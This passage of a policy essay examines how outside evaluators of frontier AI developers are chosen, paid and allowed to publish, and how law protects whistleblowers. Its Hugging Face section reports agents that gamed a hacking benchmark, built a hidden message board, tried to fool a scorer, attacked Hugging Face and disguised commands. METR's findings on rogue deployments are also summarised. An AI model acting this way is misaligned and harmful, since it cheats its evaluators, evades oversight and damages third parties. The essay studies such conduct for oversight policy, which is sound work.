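An insurer has less incentive to pay for checking when the possible losses exceed its capital. Suppose an insurer with $1 billion in capital covers Calder, and Orrin has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion in damage. The expected damage is $500 million, but the insurer can lose no more than its capital, so its expected loss is only $10 million. It would therefore pay for much less checking than the risk justifies. Insurance is better suited to common, limited harms, such as those from faulty business software, than to the catastrophes that many frontier evaluations are about.

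### Cooling-off periods

Even if Calder has no influence over an audit firm, it may still influence the people who work there. An evaluator may hope for a job at Calder, or may be a former Calder engineer who still owns its shares. Koivula and Tlaie warn that this kind of shareholding is likely in AI, because many skilled evaluators come from AI companies and often cannot sell their shares for some time.

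A cooling-off period requires people to wait before moving between certain jobs. Brundage and colleagues want one for moves in both directions between auditors and the companies they audit. For example, an engineer who left Calder might have to wait two years before auditing it, and an auditor who had examined Calder might have to wait just as long before joining it. Anthropic also lists such periods as a possible safeguard but doesn't propose a length.

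A cooling-off period makes a future job a weaker reward, because Calder cannot offer it immediately after a favourable report. It does little about old friendships or shares, so evaluators also need recusal rules like Apollo's. Cooling-off periods also reduce the supply of people in a small profession. Barnes has said that METR struggles to recruit researchers because AI companies offer rapidly rising pay, and a ban on returning to industry would make auditing jobs even less attractive. One compromise would be to bar former employees only from auditing the company they left, and auditors only from joining a company they recently examined.

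### How far the Gujarat results apply to AI

The same audit firms reported differently under different terms, and this is the finding that transfers best to AI. It suggests that recruiting honest evaluators is not enough if their income depends on the company they examine. The size of the effect probably does not transfer. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not hold in other industries, or even for environmental rules in other countries. They also followed the system for only two years, and the engineers might have started colluding with the auditors over a longer period.

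Unlike AI safety, pollution also has a legal limit and a standard way to measure it, so an engineer in Gujarat could repeat a reading and expose a false one. A second evaluator could similarly rerun Orrin on the 50 practice networks or examine another sample of Calder's logs. But two honest evaluators might disagree about whether Orrin is deceptive, and a regulator that paid for agreement could encourage them to copy each other. Paying for accuracy therefore suits narrow, repeatable tests better than broad judgements about safety.

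Altered results are also harder to detect when few companies are audited. The economists had readings from hundreds of plants, so they could see that suspiciously many fell just below the limit. If Calder's auditor reports that Orrin broke into 4 networks when the limit is 5, nobody can tell from that one score whether the auditor adjusted it. And because there are so few frontier developers, each one is a more important customer to auditors, which strengthens the case for not letting developers choose their own.

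The audits in Gujarat had legal force, yet about 30% of the plants in each group submitted no report in the first year. The worst polluters may have been the most likely not to report. Paying AI auditors from a central pool and assigning them at random could make them more honest, but if audits remain voluntary, the developers with the most to hide could refuse to take part.

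## Who decides what an evaluator may publish?

An evaluator with access to a developer's systems may still not be free to publish what it finds. Developers grant access under contracts that often give them some editorial control, meaning power over the wording and publication of the findings. With that control, Calder could delete the sentence saying that Orrin broke into 7 of 50 networks, even if a regulator had chosen and paid a strict evaluator.

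The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) includes a question to AI companies that lists a range of arrangements. In the loosest, evaluators publish without the company's approval once the model is released. In a stricter one, they publish after the company has reviewed and possibly redacted the report. In another, the company reviews the report and publishes it itself.

### The approval clause

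METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025 under one of the stricter arrangements. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists the evaluation among the reports that evaluators published after OpenAI had reviewed them for confidentiality and accuracy. OpenAI also published sample clauses from its agreements with evaluators, which require an evaluator to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing research based on its work. The clauses treat both the evaluator's results and the terms of the agreement as OpenAI's confidential information, so an evaluator that found the terms too strict would have needed permission to tell readers what they were.

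The clauses treat a result differently depending on whether the model is public. One lets researchers publish results from versions that OpenAI has made generally available, but keeps results from unreleased versions confidential. Suppose an evaluator finds that a developer's new model can break into hospital networks, and the developer decides not to release it. The evaluator needs the developer's permission to publish, and nobody else can repeat the test because they can't get access to the model. If the model had been harmless, the developer would have released it, and anyone could have run the same test and published the results. The rule is therefore strictest for models that are too dangerous to release. One clause ends confidentiality after two years, but not for trade secrets.

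OpenAI says it reviews reports to protect confidential information and catch factual errors. A factual check is useful because evaluators make errors, but a company can point out an error without the power to block the report. An evaluator that needs approval may also soften a passage before submitting the report.

### Leaving without a trace

METR negotiated better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public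 report without giving any company the right to approve it. The companies saw a draft a week in advance, and METR made only minor edits and additions in response.

Two other terms favoured the companies. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. A company could also leave the project without METR telling anyone, provided it had not yet approved the release of its information.

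Letting companies leave an evaluation silently can make an industry look safer than it is. Suppose five companies join, each has a 20% chance of a serious problem that the evaluator would find, and any company with such a problem leaves. The chance that at least one of the five has a problem is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Yet the published report will never include a serious problem, because it covers only the companies that stayed. A company can also use the threat of leaving as leverage when it negotiates redactions.

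METR still concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not ones that would be hard to shut down. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The companies that stayed accepted some unfavorable findings, but readers cannot tell whether another company left.

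An evaluator could prevent silent exits by announcing each project at the start. Some companies would then decline to join, which is presumably why METR offered the option of a silent exit. A public list of past work is a weaker remedy. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists its assessments of each company's models. The list includes Claude Opus 4.6, with a note that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment.

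METR also admitted that its need for good relationships with the companies had affected its judgement. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it set a high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Leaving out a claim one can't defend is ordinary caution, but avoiding comparisons withholds more useful information, because a regulator would want to know which company monitors its agents worst.

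METR's admission shows that money is only part of the problem, because even an evaluator that takes no fees from a company can lose access by publishing a harsh report.

### The Hugging Face investigation

Outsiders had a harder task after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym, in which each agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string, or "flag". Some tasks were impossible by mistake. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and noticed one another through the server from which they installed software. They built a message board by creating folders on that server, and about 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000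 messages and files.

Within hours, agents worked out how the benchmark generated its flags. But they expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating, so they set out to fool it. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone. The investigators found commands that agents had successfully disguised, all on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

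At the end of July, OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research for a two-day visit. After they asked how OpenAI had assembled its data and noted gaps in it, OpenAI invited them back twice, for two days each time. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. Their private drafts led to better evidence only because OpenAI chose to respond.

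OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and the agreement limited them to seven questions about the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation* notes that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, before this period, and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after it. Both facts come from OpenAI's talk at Black Hat, a security conference. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. On 28 July, the day before the first visit, METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents. METR's *Updates* describes it as covering the questions to answer, the access required and how to share the findings. The Decoder's headline about the proposal focused on root causes, but METR's staff then had no mandate to investigate them.

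OpenAI could redact any non-public information. Almost everything about an incident inside a company is non-public, so this power covered nearly all the evidence. But the investigators, Wijk and colleagues, could describe the scope and terms of their work, and they agreed with OpenAI on wording to mark redactions. They state at the top of their report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. OpenAI also commented on matters other than confidentiality, and they changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response.

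The evaluators acknowledge that a harsh report might discourage developers from letting outsiders in after the next serious incident, and that this concern affected their decisions while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions, thank OpenAI for its openness and call the exercise an excellent precedent. The praise deserves weight because OpenAI shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts while its own inquiry was still under way, but the pressure that softened the criticism could also have encouraged the praise.

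OpenAI published its own account on the same day. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), it ran to 37 pages, compared with 91 for the outside report. OpenAI had drawn on the investigators' findings, but the investigators had not seen its report and had no mandate to check its claims. They had also relied on AI agents to analyse most of the transcripts, though more people and more time might have reduced that reliance. Mother Jones quotes Greenblatt as saying that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

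That summer, METR and Redwood also each sent a researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. This pilot ran from 21 July to 11 August, overlapping with the Hugging Face investigation, but OpenAI and the two evaluators agreed to stricter publication terms for it. CNA reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary, which came out on 22 October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so, so a reader could not assume that a summary without marked redactions was complete. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future.

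### The September pledges

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators with employee-level access and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access", and days later OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

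Evaluators published their own conditions that month. By October, the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter had more than 200 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. It calls for independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. Protection matters because a company that cannot edit a report may still punish the evaluators by refusing them access in future. On 14 October, METR also proposed private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access.

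The companies' private negotiations did not match their public statements. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report, cites two people familiar with the talks who said that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. The companies feared that embedded evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both would protect secrets, but employees may speak less freely in front of a colleague, and the ban would be hard on evaluators with small teams.

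Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all its negotiations. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It described its standard practice as redacting confidential information and letting evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. The pilot summary that METR and Redwood published on 22 October came from an agreement that did not allow such disclosure.

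### What Anthropic put in place

On 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories it defined in advance. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR may publicly describe these redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

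These terms come close to Amodei's pledge, but they apply only to METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. This tier includes SecureBio, which is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute publicly. The third tier adds employee-like access, and METR is the only evaluator in it.

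Infobae reports that Anthropic itself lists freedom to publish among four conditions for evaluating frontier models, along with expertise, independence and sufficient access. Its first tier does not meet that condition. Anthropic argues that it should approve newcomers' reports because they are still learning how its models work and building a relationship with the company. A newcomer might misread its data, but one that discovers something serious would also need Anthropic's permission to publish it. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the current review, so SecureBio has a reason not to annoy the company until then.

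Even METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. The first two have little to do with whether Claude is dangerous, but architecture could matter. If a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, outsiders would have less reason to trust its chain of thought. An evaluator that cannot see the design would have to infer such a change from the model's behaviour.

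Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. But METR is there by invitation, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs adds that banks get whole teams with rotating staff and that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. Security firms may favour larger audits because they sell related services, but the Hugging Face investigation showed that the material from one incident can quickly overwhelm a few people.

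METR has since published two reviews of sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. A harder test of the new terms will come when METR wants to publish something that Anthropic wants to redact.

### OpenAI's November agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro quotes the company as saying the assessments also support its commitments under the White House Accord, which does not specify how outside assessments should work. The four agreements differ considerably.

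Apollo's terms with OpenAI are the most detailed available publicly. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reproduces them. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports on whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it may not request them just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

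Under another restriction, Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose Calder accepted the same terms and an engineer told the evaluator that Orrin's hacking filter had been off for five days. If the evaluator can find the gap in the filter's logs, it can publish it. If it cannot access the logs, it must ask Calder to confirm the engineer's account. If Calder declines, the evaluator can report only that Calder declined and how this limits its conclusions. The rule prevents an evaluator from publishing office rumours, but it also gives the company some control over facts that only its staff know.

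METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed in October, which was a broad survey of the worst things a developer's agents might do. A wider assessment of OpenAI's monitoring still depends on agreement about its scope.

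Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, but it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will help monitor and debug training. It will share what it learns mainly with OpenAI's researchers and publish some of it. Zvi thinks this resembles contract work more than independent assessment, and the description of the work supports his view.

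The table compares these agreements with the earlier ones.

| Agreement | Who sets the scope | Who may redact | Are redactions disclosed? | Who approves publication | Can the company withdraw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5 (2025) | Agreed with OpenAI; METR used its own methods | OpenAI | Unclear | OpenAI | It could refuse approval |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report (May 2026) | METR, in consultation with the companies | Each company, for its own non-public information | Only if METR considers them highly relevant | METR | Yes, silently, until it approves the release of its information |
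| Hugging Face investigation (August 2026) | Agreed with OpenAI, which set the dates | OpenAI, for any non-public information | Yes, if important to the conclusions | The investigators, after redaction | Unclear |
| METR and Redwood's monitoring pilot (published 22 October 2026) | Unclear | OpenAI, for sensitive information | Not independently | The evaluators, but only for a broad summary | Unclear |
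| Anthropic with METR (from 15 October 2026) | METR, outside the excluded categories | Anthropic, in narrow predefined categories | Yes, and METR may dispute them | METR | Unclear |
| OpenAI with Apollo Research (16 November 2026) | Agreed in advance | OpenAI, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Yes, with their effect on the conclusions | Apollo, subject to redaction and OpenAI's confirmation of staff accounts | Unclear |
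| OpenAI with METR, Transluce and Goodfire (16 November 2026) | Agreed in advance; narrower than METR proposed | OpenAI, for confidential information | Major ones, under OpenAI's stated practice | The assessors, after redaction; Transluce cannot report on internal-only models | Unclear |

Publication terms have improved since 2025, when OpenAI's standard clauses required its written approval to publish. The November agreements still fall well short of giving assessors employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read Slack, where staff discuss their work. If someone who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with a serious concern is unlikely to raise it on those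 terms, particularly after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was the investigators' technical contact for the Hugging Face case and now says OpenAI is quietly abandoning Altman's promise.

Zvi adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main job. He still welcomes the agreements as voluntary work with credible partners. Nathan Calvin calls METR's assignment extremely narrow but considers the collaborations a reasonable first step.

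OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said assessors get deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims they are testing. OpenAI is right that embedded evaluations have no official standard yet, but by November the evaluators' letter and METR's proposals were public, and Anthropic had already agreed to more generous terms with one of the same organisations. The lack of a standard explains why OpenAI had to negotiate its own terms, but not why it offered less access than Altman had promised.

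The evaluators' position is more understandable, because if METR had refused the narrow assignment, the public would have learned nothing about that training run. But each time an evaluator accepts such an assignment, the company can say that outsiders have examined it. In the Reuters report that The Indian Express carried, Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, says that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that they give something up for their privileged access. Evaluators have more bargaining power together than alone, so they have good reason to agree on minimum conditions and refuse work that doesn't meet them.

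### Redacting for security or for embarrassment

Even generous terms leave room for argument about what a company may remove. Developers have real secrets to protect, but a company may also describe an embarrassing fact as sensitive. A rule to separate the two could have three parts:

- The company must name a specific harm that publication would cause, other than damage to its reputation.
- It must be willing to remove the same kind of detail from a favourable report.
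- The conclusion must stay in the report, with a note that some evidence is missing.

In the Hugging Face investigation, the investigators gave OpenAI a private report that quoted over 100 passages of the agents' raw chain of thought. OpenAI limited the public report to thirty such passages, citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased others in curly brackets.

On the first point, OpenAI has a plausible case. Raw reasoning might reveal something about how it trains its models, and competitors could train their own models on enough of it. It is less clear why thirty short quotations are safe but a hundred are not. On the second, a limit on the number of quotations applies equally to flattering and damaging ones, provided that the investigators choose which to keep. The redaction clearly passes the third part, because the conclusions remained and readers can see which passages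 are paraphrases. The limit therefore looks like protection of trade secrets, though it may be stricter than OpenAI needed. However, Wijk and colleagues were sometimes unsure what a passage meant, and readers who see only a paraphrase cannot judge for themselves.

Only someone who can read the missing text can apply the rule. Anthropic had METR do this for Anthropic's own risk reports before it embedded METR's team. In 2025 it gave METR an unredacted report and a draft internal review, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* considered five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its February 2026 report. But when the dispute is over an evaluator's own report, the evaluator is a party to it. If METR calls a redaction unjustified and Anthropic disagrees, readers can't tell which is right. The independent mediator that Brundage and colleagues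 propose for disputes about access could also settle these disputes.

Rules on redaction cannot fill the gaps left by subjects an evaluator was never allowed to examine. If OpenAI had removed a chapter on how training encouraged the agents to cheat, the investigators could have told readers that something important was missing, but the agreement excluded that subject, so there was no chapter to remove. Evaluators can show readers these gaps by publishing both what they asked to examine and what the company allowed. Apollo has promised to list the questions it could not assess, and METR has said that its report on Anthropic will describe the limits on its scope and access.

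## Who is protected when they report a hidden or weakened test?

Evaluators can list the questions a company refused to let them study, but they can't list tests they don't know about. If Calder tried Orrin on three sets of networks and reported only the lowest score, an evaluator who repeated the published test would get the same score. Only the people who ran the other two tests would know that those results had been left out.

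Employees may also notice a weak safeguard before it fails. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, describes a letter that 20 Democrats in the US House of Representatives sent to OpenAI on 29 October. The letter, relying on The New York Times, says that two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings in its August reply to an earlier letter.

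### The OpenAI dismissals

In September 2026, OpenAI's security team asked three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones. The company was investigating a leak, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation republished by Hindustan Times. The Information had reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Balesni said the security team suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, of being the source. The team found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to delete automatically. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three.

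Two of the fired OpenAI employees link their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators. Korbak, the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, says the company told him orally that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. Balesni, who also worked on the Hugging Face case, says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, as KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports.

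Wang says OpenAI gave her a different reason, that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information.

OpenAI says it dismissed them for breaking clear policies on sensitive information. Its statement, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), refers to a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers have described and says the company has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason. It also said it had no problem with Wang's email access itself. It has not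 said publicly what information any of them mishandled.

Both sides agree that the three worked on safety and that OpenAI objected to the use of Signal. They disagree about whether anyone mishandled confidential information and whether OpenAI's stated reasons for the firings were the real ones. OpenAI has also been inconsistent about how much the outside contacts mattered. In its first statement, OpenAI cited violations that included work with an external evaluation organisation, according to *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (AFP, in The Standard). A week later, the company alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not link it to METR, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

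The public evidence can't settle the dispute. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, which is a good reason to withhold the details from the public but not from the people it dismissed. Balesni has invited the company to write to them directly. The deleted messages don't help either side. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, but using them also erased records that might have cleared him.

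Whatever OpenAI's motive, its remaining staff don't know which conversations could get them fired. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. In a letter to OpenAI's leadership, the three fired researchers say they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They also asked the company for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations, as quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Anthropic has such a rule for METR. Its staff should share information unless it falls into an excluded category, so an engineer can check before speaking.

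The 20 House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked OpenAI what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked OpenAI to promise not to fire employees who share safety information, and set a deadline of 13 November. Their letter does not oblige OpenAI to reply. Three days after the deadline, OpenAI announced its agreements with outside assessors. Zvi reports that all three researchers objected to the terms, which they believe make it easy for OpenAI to hide things.

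### OpenAI's exit agreements of 2024

Employees who leave a company can usually speak more freely, but OpenAI once discouraged that too, with a non-disparagement clause in its exit papers, a promise not to criticise the company. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that staff who broke the promise or refused to make it could lose all their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. For many employees of a fast-growing company, those shares are worth far more than a year's salary.

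After the terms became public in May 2024, OpenAI told CNBC that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. Portfolio's *Visszavonta vitatott kilépési záradékát az OpenAI* (2024) reports that the company removed the clause from its standard papers and released former employees from it, except where the promise was mutual. That exception means a company can still negotiate a mutual promise with a departing employee who knows something damaging. Even if OpenAI never enforced the clause, people who believed it might do so had reason to keep quiet.

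The following month, current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprinted. They argued that when governments do not oversee these companies effectively, employees are "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public" (quoted in The Drum's *AI researchers with ties to OpenAI and Google speak up*, 2024). The signatories asked companies to drop non-disparagement agreements that cover risk-related concerns and to provide an anonymous way to report such concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.

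### What the law protects

Two California laws, a federal bill and EU law address parts of this problem. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors that opens by 2029. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and the Senate referred it to a committee. The EU's AI Act extends the Whistleblower Directive to breaches of AI rules, with protection starting in August 2026 under the act's original timetable. The AI Office opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025.

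| Law | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A frontier developer's employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's AI safety rules | California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem | The employee can sue, ask a court to halt the retaliation, and recover legal fees |
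| AB 1405 | Employees of registered AI auditors | Their own employer's breaches of the law | The Attorney General, the Labor Commissioner or the registry's misconduct channel | The state can remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case for enforcement |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, serious dangers from AI, and security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology | Federal regulators and law enforcement, Congress, or superiors | A complaint to the Department of Labor, then a lawsuit; reinstatement, double back pay and damages |
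| EU Whistleblower Directive, with the AI Act | Workers, former workers, contractors, job applicants and others with a work-related connection | Breaches of the AI Act | The company's internal channel, a competent authority or the AI Office; the public only under certain conditions | Interim relief and compensation through national courts |

Under SB 53, once a covered employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A general claim that the employee broke company policies would probably not be enough. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But if only a few engineers ran the test, the company may soon work out who reported it.

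The protection in AB 1405 is much narrower. Anyone may report a registered auditor's misconduct, but the law prohibits retaliation only by auditors against their own employees (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). It doesn't entitle those employees to compensation or to get their jobs back, although other labour laws may.

### An engineer tells the evaluator

Suppose a Calder engineer tells an outside evaluator that the company dropped a test in which Orrin broke into 7 of 50 networks. The evaluator is the obvious choice because it can ask for the logs and understand them, but none of these laws clearly protects the engineer for telling it.

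SB 53 protects the engineer only if they are a covered employee. Someone who tests Orrin for dangerous abilities probably is, but someone who maintains its servers may not be, even if they saw the result being deleted. The dropped test must also point to a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. A result involving seven practice networks might not suggest harm on that scale. The engineer would have a stronger case if leaving out the test made Calder's public statements about such risks materially misleading, because SB 53 prohibits such statements.

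Even then, a private evaluator is not on SB 53's list of recipients. The law would protect the engineer's report if the same facts went to the Attorney General. California's general whistleblower law covers all employees who report suspected illegality, but it limits protection to reports made to recipients such as government agencies and people with authority inside the company. In the OpenAI case, warnings that Korbak and Balesni gave their superiors could count as protected reports if they met SB 53's other conditions, but talking to METR, a private evaluator, would not.

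AB 1405 does not protect Calder's engineer, but starting in 2029 it could protect someone at the audit firm. Suppose the engineer's information reaches a junior auditor, whose boss removes it from the report to please Calder. If the firm is registered and state law requires the audit, the junior auditor could report the boss to the state. But many evaluations of frontier models are voluntary, so AB 1405 would not apply to them.

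The federal bill would protect the engineer even if they were a contractor, but it also lists authorities and superiors as recipients of reports, not private evaluators. EU law covers more people, including former workers. An engineer in San Francisco can report to the AI Office, but may not be protected from dismissal under American law. EU law also lets companies hire an outside party to run their internal reporting channel, so if Calder gave its evaluator that role, a European employee who used the channel could be protected.

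American lawmakers could go further by adding evaluators to the list of recipients. Companies can reasonably object that an evaluator may also work with their competitors and lacks a regulator's legal duties. Lawmakers could therefore protect only the sharing of information relevant to the evaluation with evaluators who have signed a confidentiality agreement. Unless the law protects reports to evaluators, the engineer's safest course is to report to the Attorney General first, though that office may have few people who can tell a suppressed test from one Calder dropped because it was faulty.

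### Researchers outside the company

Outside researchers can test the public model themselves and sometimes find what a company left out. They have no job at the company to lose, but developers can close their accounts or sue them. Many terms of service prohibit attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, though researchers often make such attempts to find out whether the safeguards work. The artist Reid Southen lost his account with Midjourney, an image generator, after showing that it could reproduce frames from films. He opened two more accounts to continue and lost those as well.

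*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI companies make two commitments. In a legal safe harbour, the company promises not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. In a technical safe harbour, it promises not to suspend their accounts for that research. Researchers need both, because a company that has promised not to sue could still close their accounts halfway through a study. Many companies already gave special access to researchers they had selected. The paper suggested that universities or other independent bodies could vet researchers instead, with an appeals process for those who lose their accounts.

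A second proposal led by Longpre, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), deals with what happens after a researcher finds a flaw. It calls for a standard report form, disclosure programmes with legal protection at every major developer, and a centre that passes reports to everyone affected. A trick that gets past Orrin's safeguards may also work on other companies' models, so telling only Calder could leave those companies' users exposed.

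Companies have adopted parts of these ideas. In August 2024, Anthropic offered invited researchers up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks, techniques that get past a model's safeguards on many topics. Such a programme pays for the flaws the company asks about, which may not include a misleading benchmark score. In January 2026, HackerOne, a firm that runs such programmes, published a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI research. Companies that adopt it agree to treat this research as authorised and not to take legal action over it. Adoption is voluntary, and each company's promise covers only its own systems.

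The main worry about safe harbours is that criminals could use them as cover. A researcher and a thief might send Orrin the same request for help breaking into a bank, and either could claim to be testing Orrin's safeguards. If Calder exempted everyone who made that claim, the exemption would not screen out criminals. Vetting researchers in advance reduces this risk but may exclude people without a university affiliation. A company could let anyone test harmless substitutes, such as practice networks, and reserve the most dangerous requests for vetted researchers.

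Well-meaning researchers can still do damage if they test carelessly. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own evaluations, and an outsider with fewer safeguards could cause a similar accident. Longpre and colleagues would therefore protect only researchers who follow certain rules, such as avoiding harm and respecting people's privacy. Calder could still sue a researcher who pointed Orrin at a real hospital, and so could the hospital, since Calder's promise doesn't bind anyone else. If Calder alone decides whether a researcher followed the rules, it can call any embarrassing test careless, so the safe harbour needs a court or an independent reviewer to settle disputes.

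## What stops a developer from loosening its own safety rules?

A whistleblower can report that Calder broke a safety rule only if the rule still exists. Developers set out most of their rules on dangerous models in safety frameworks, which they write themselves and can rewrite. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that 11 other companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026.

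### How a framework works and who can change it

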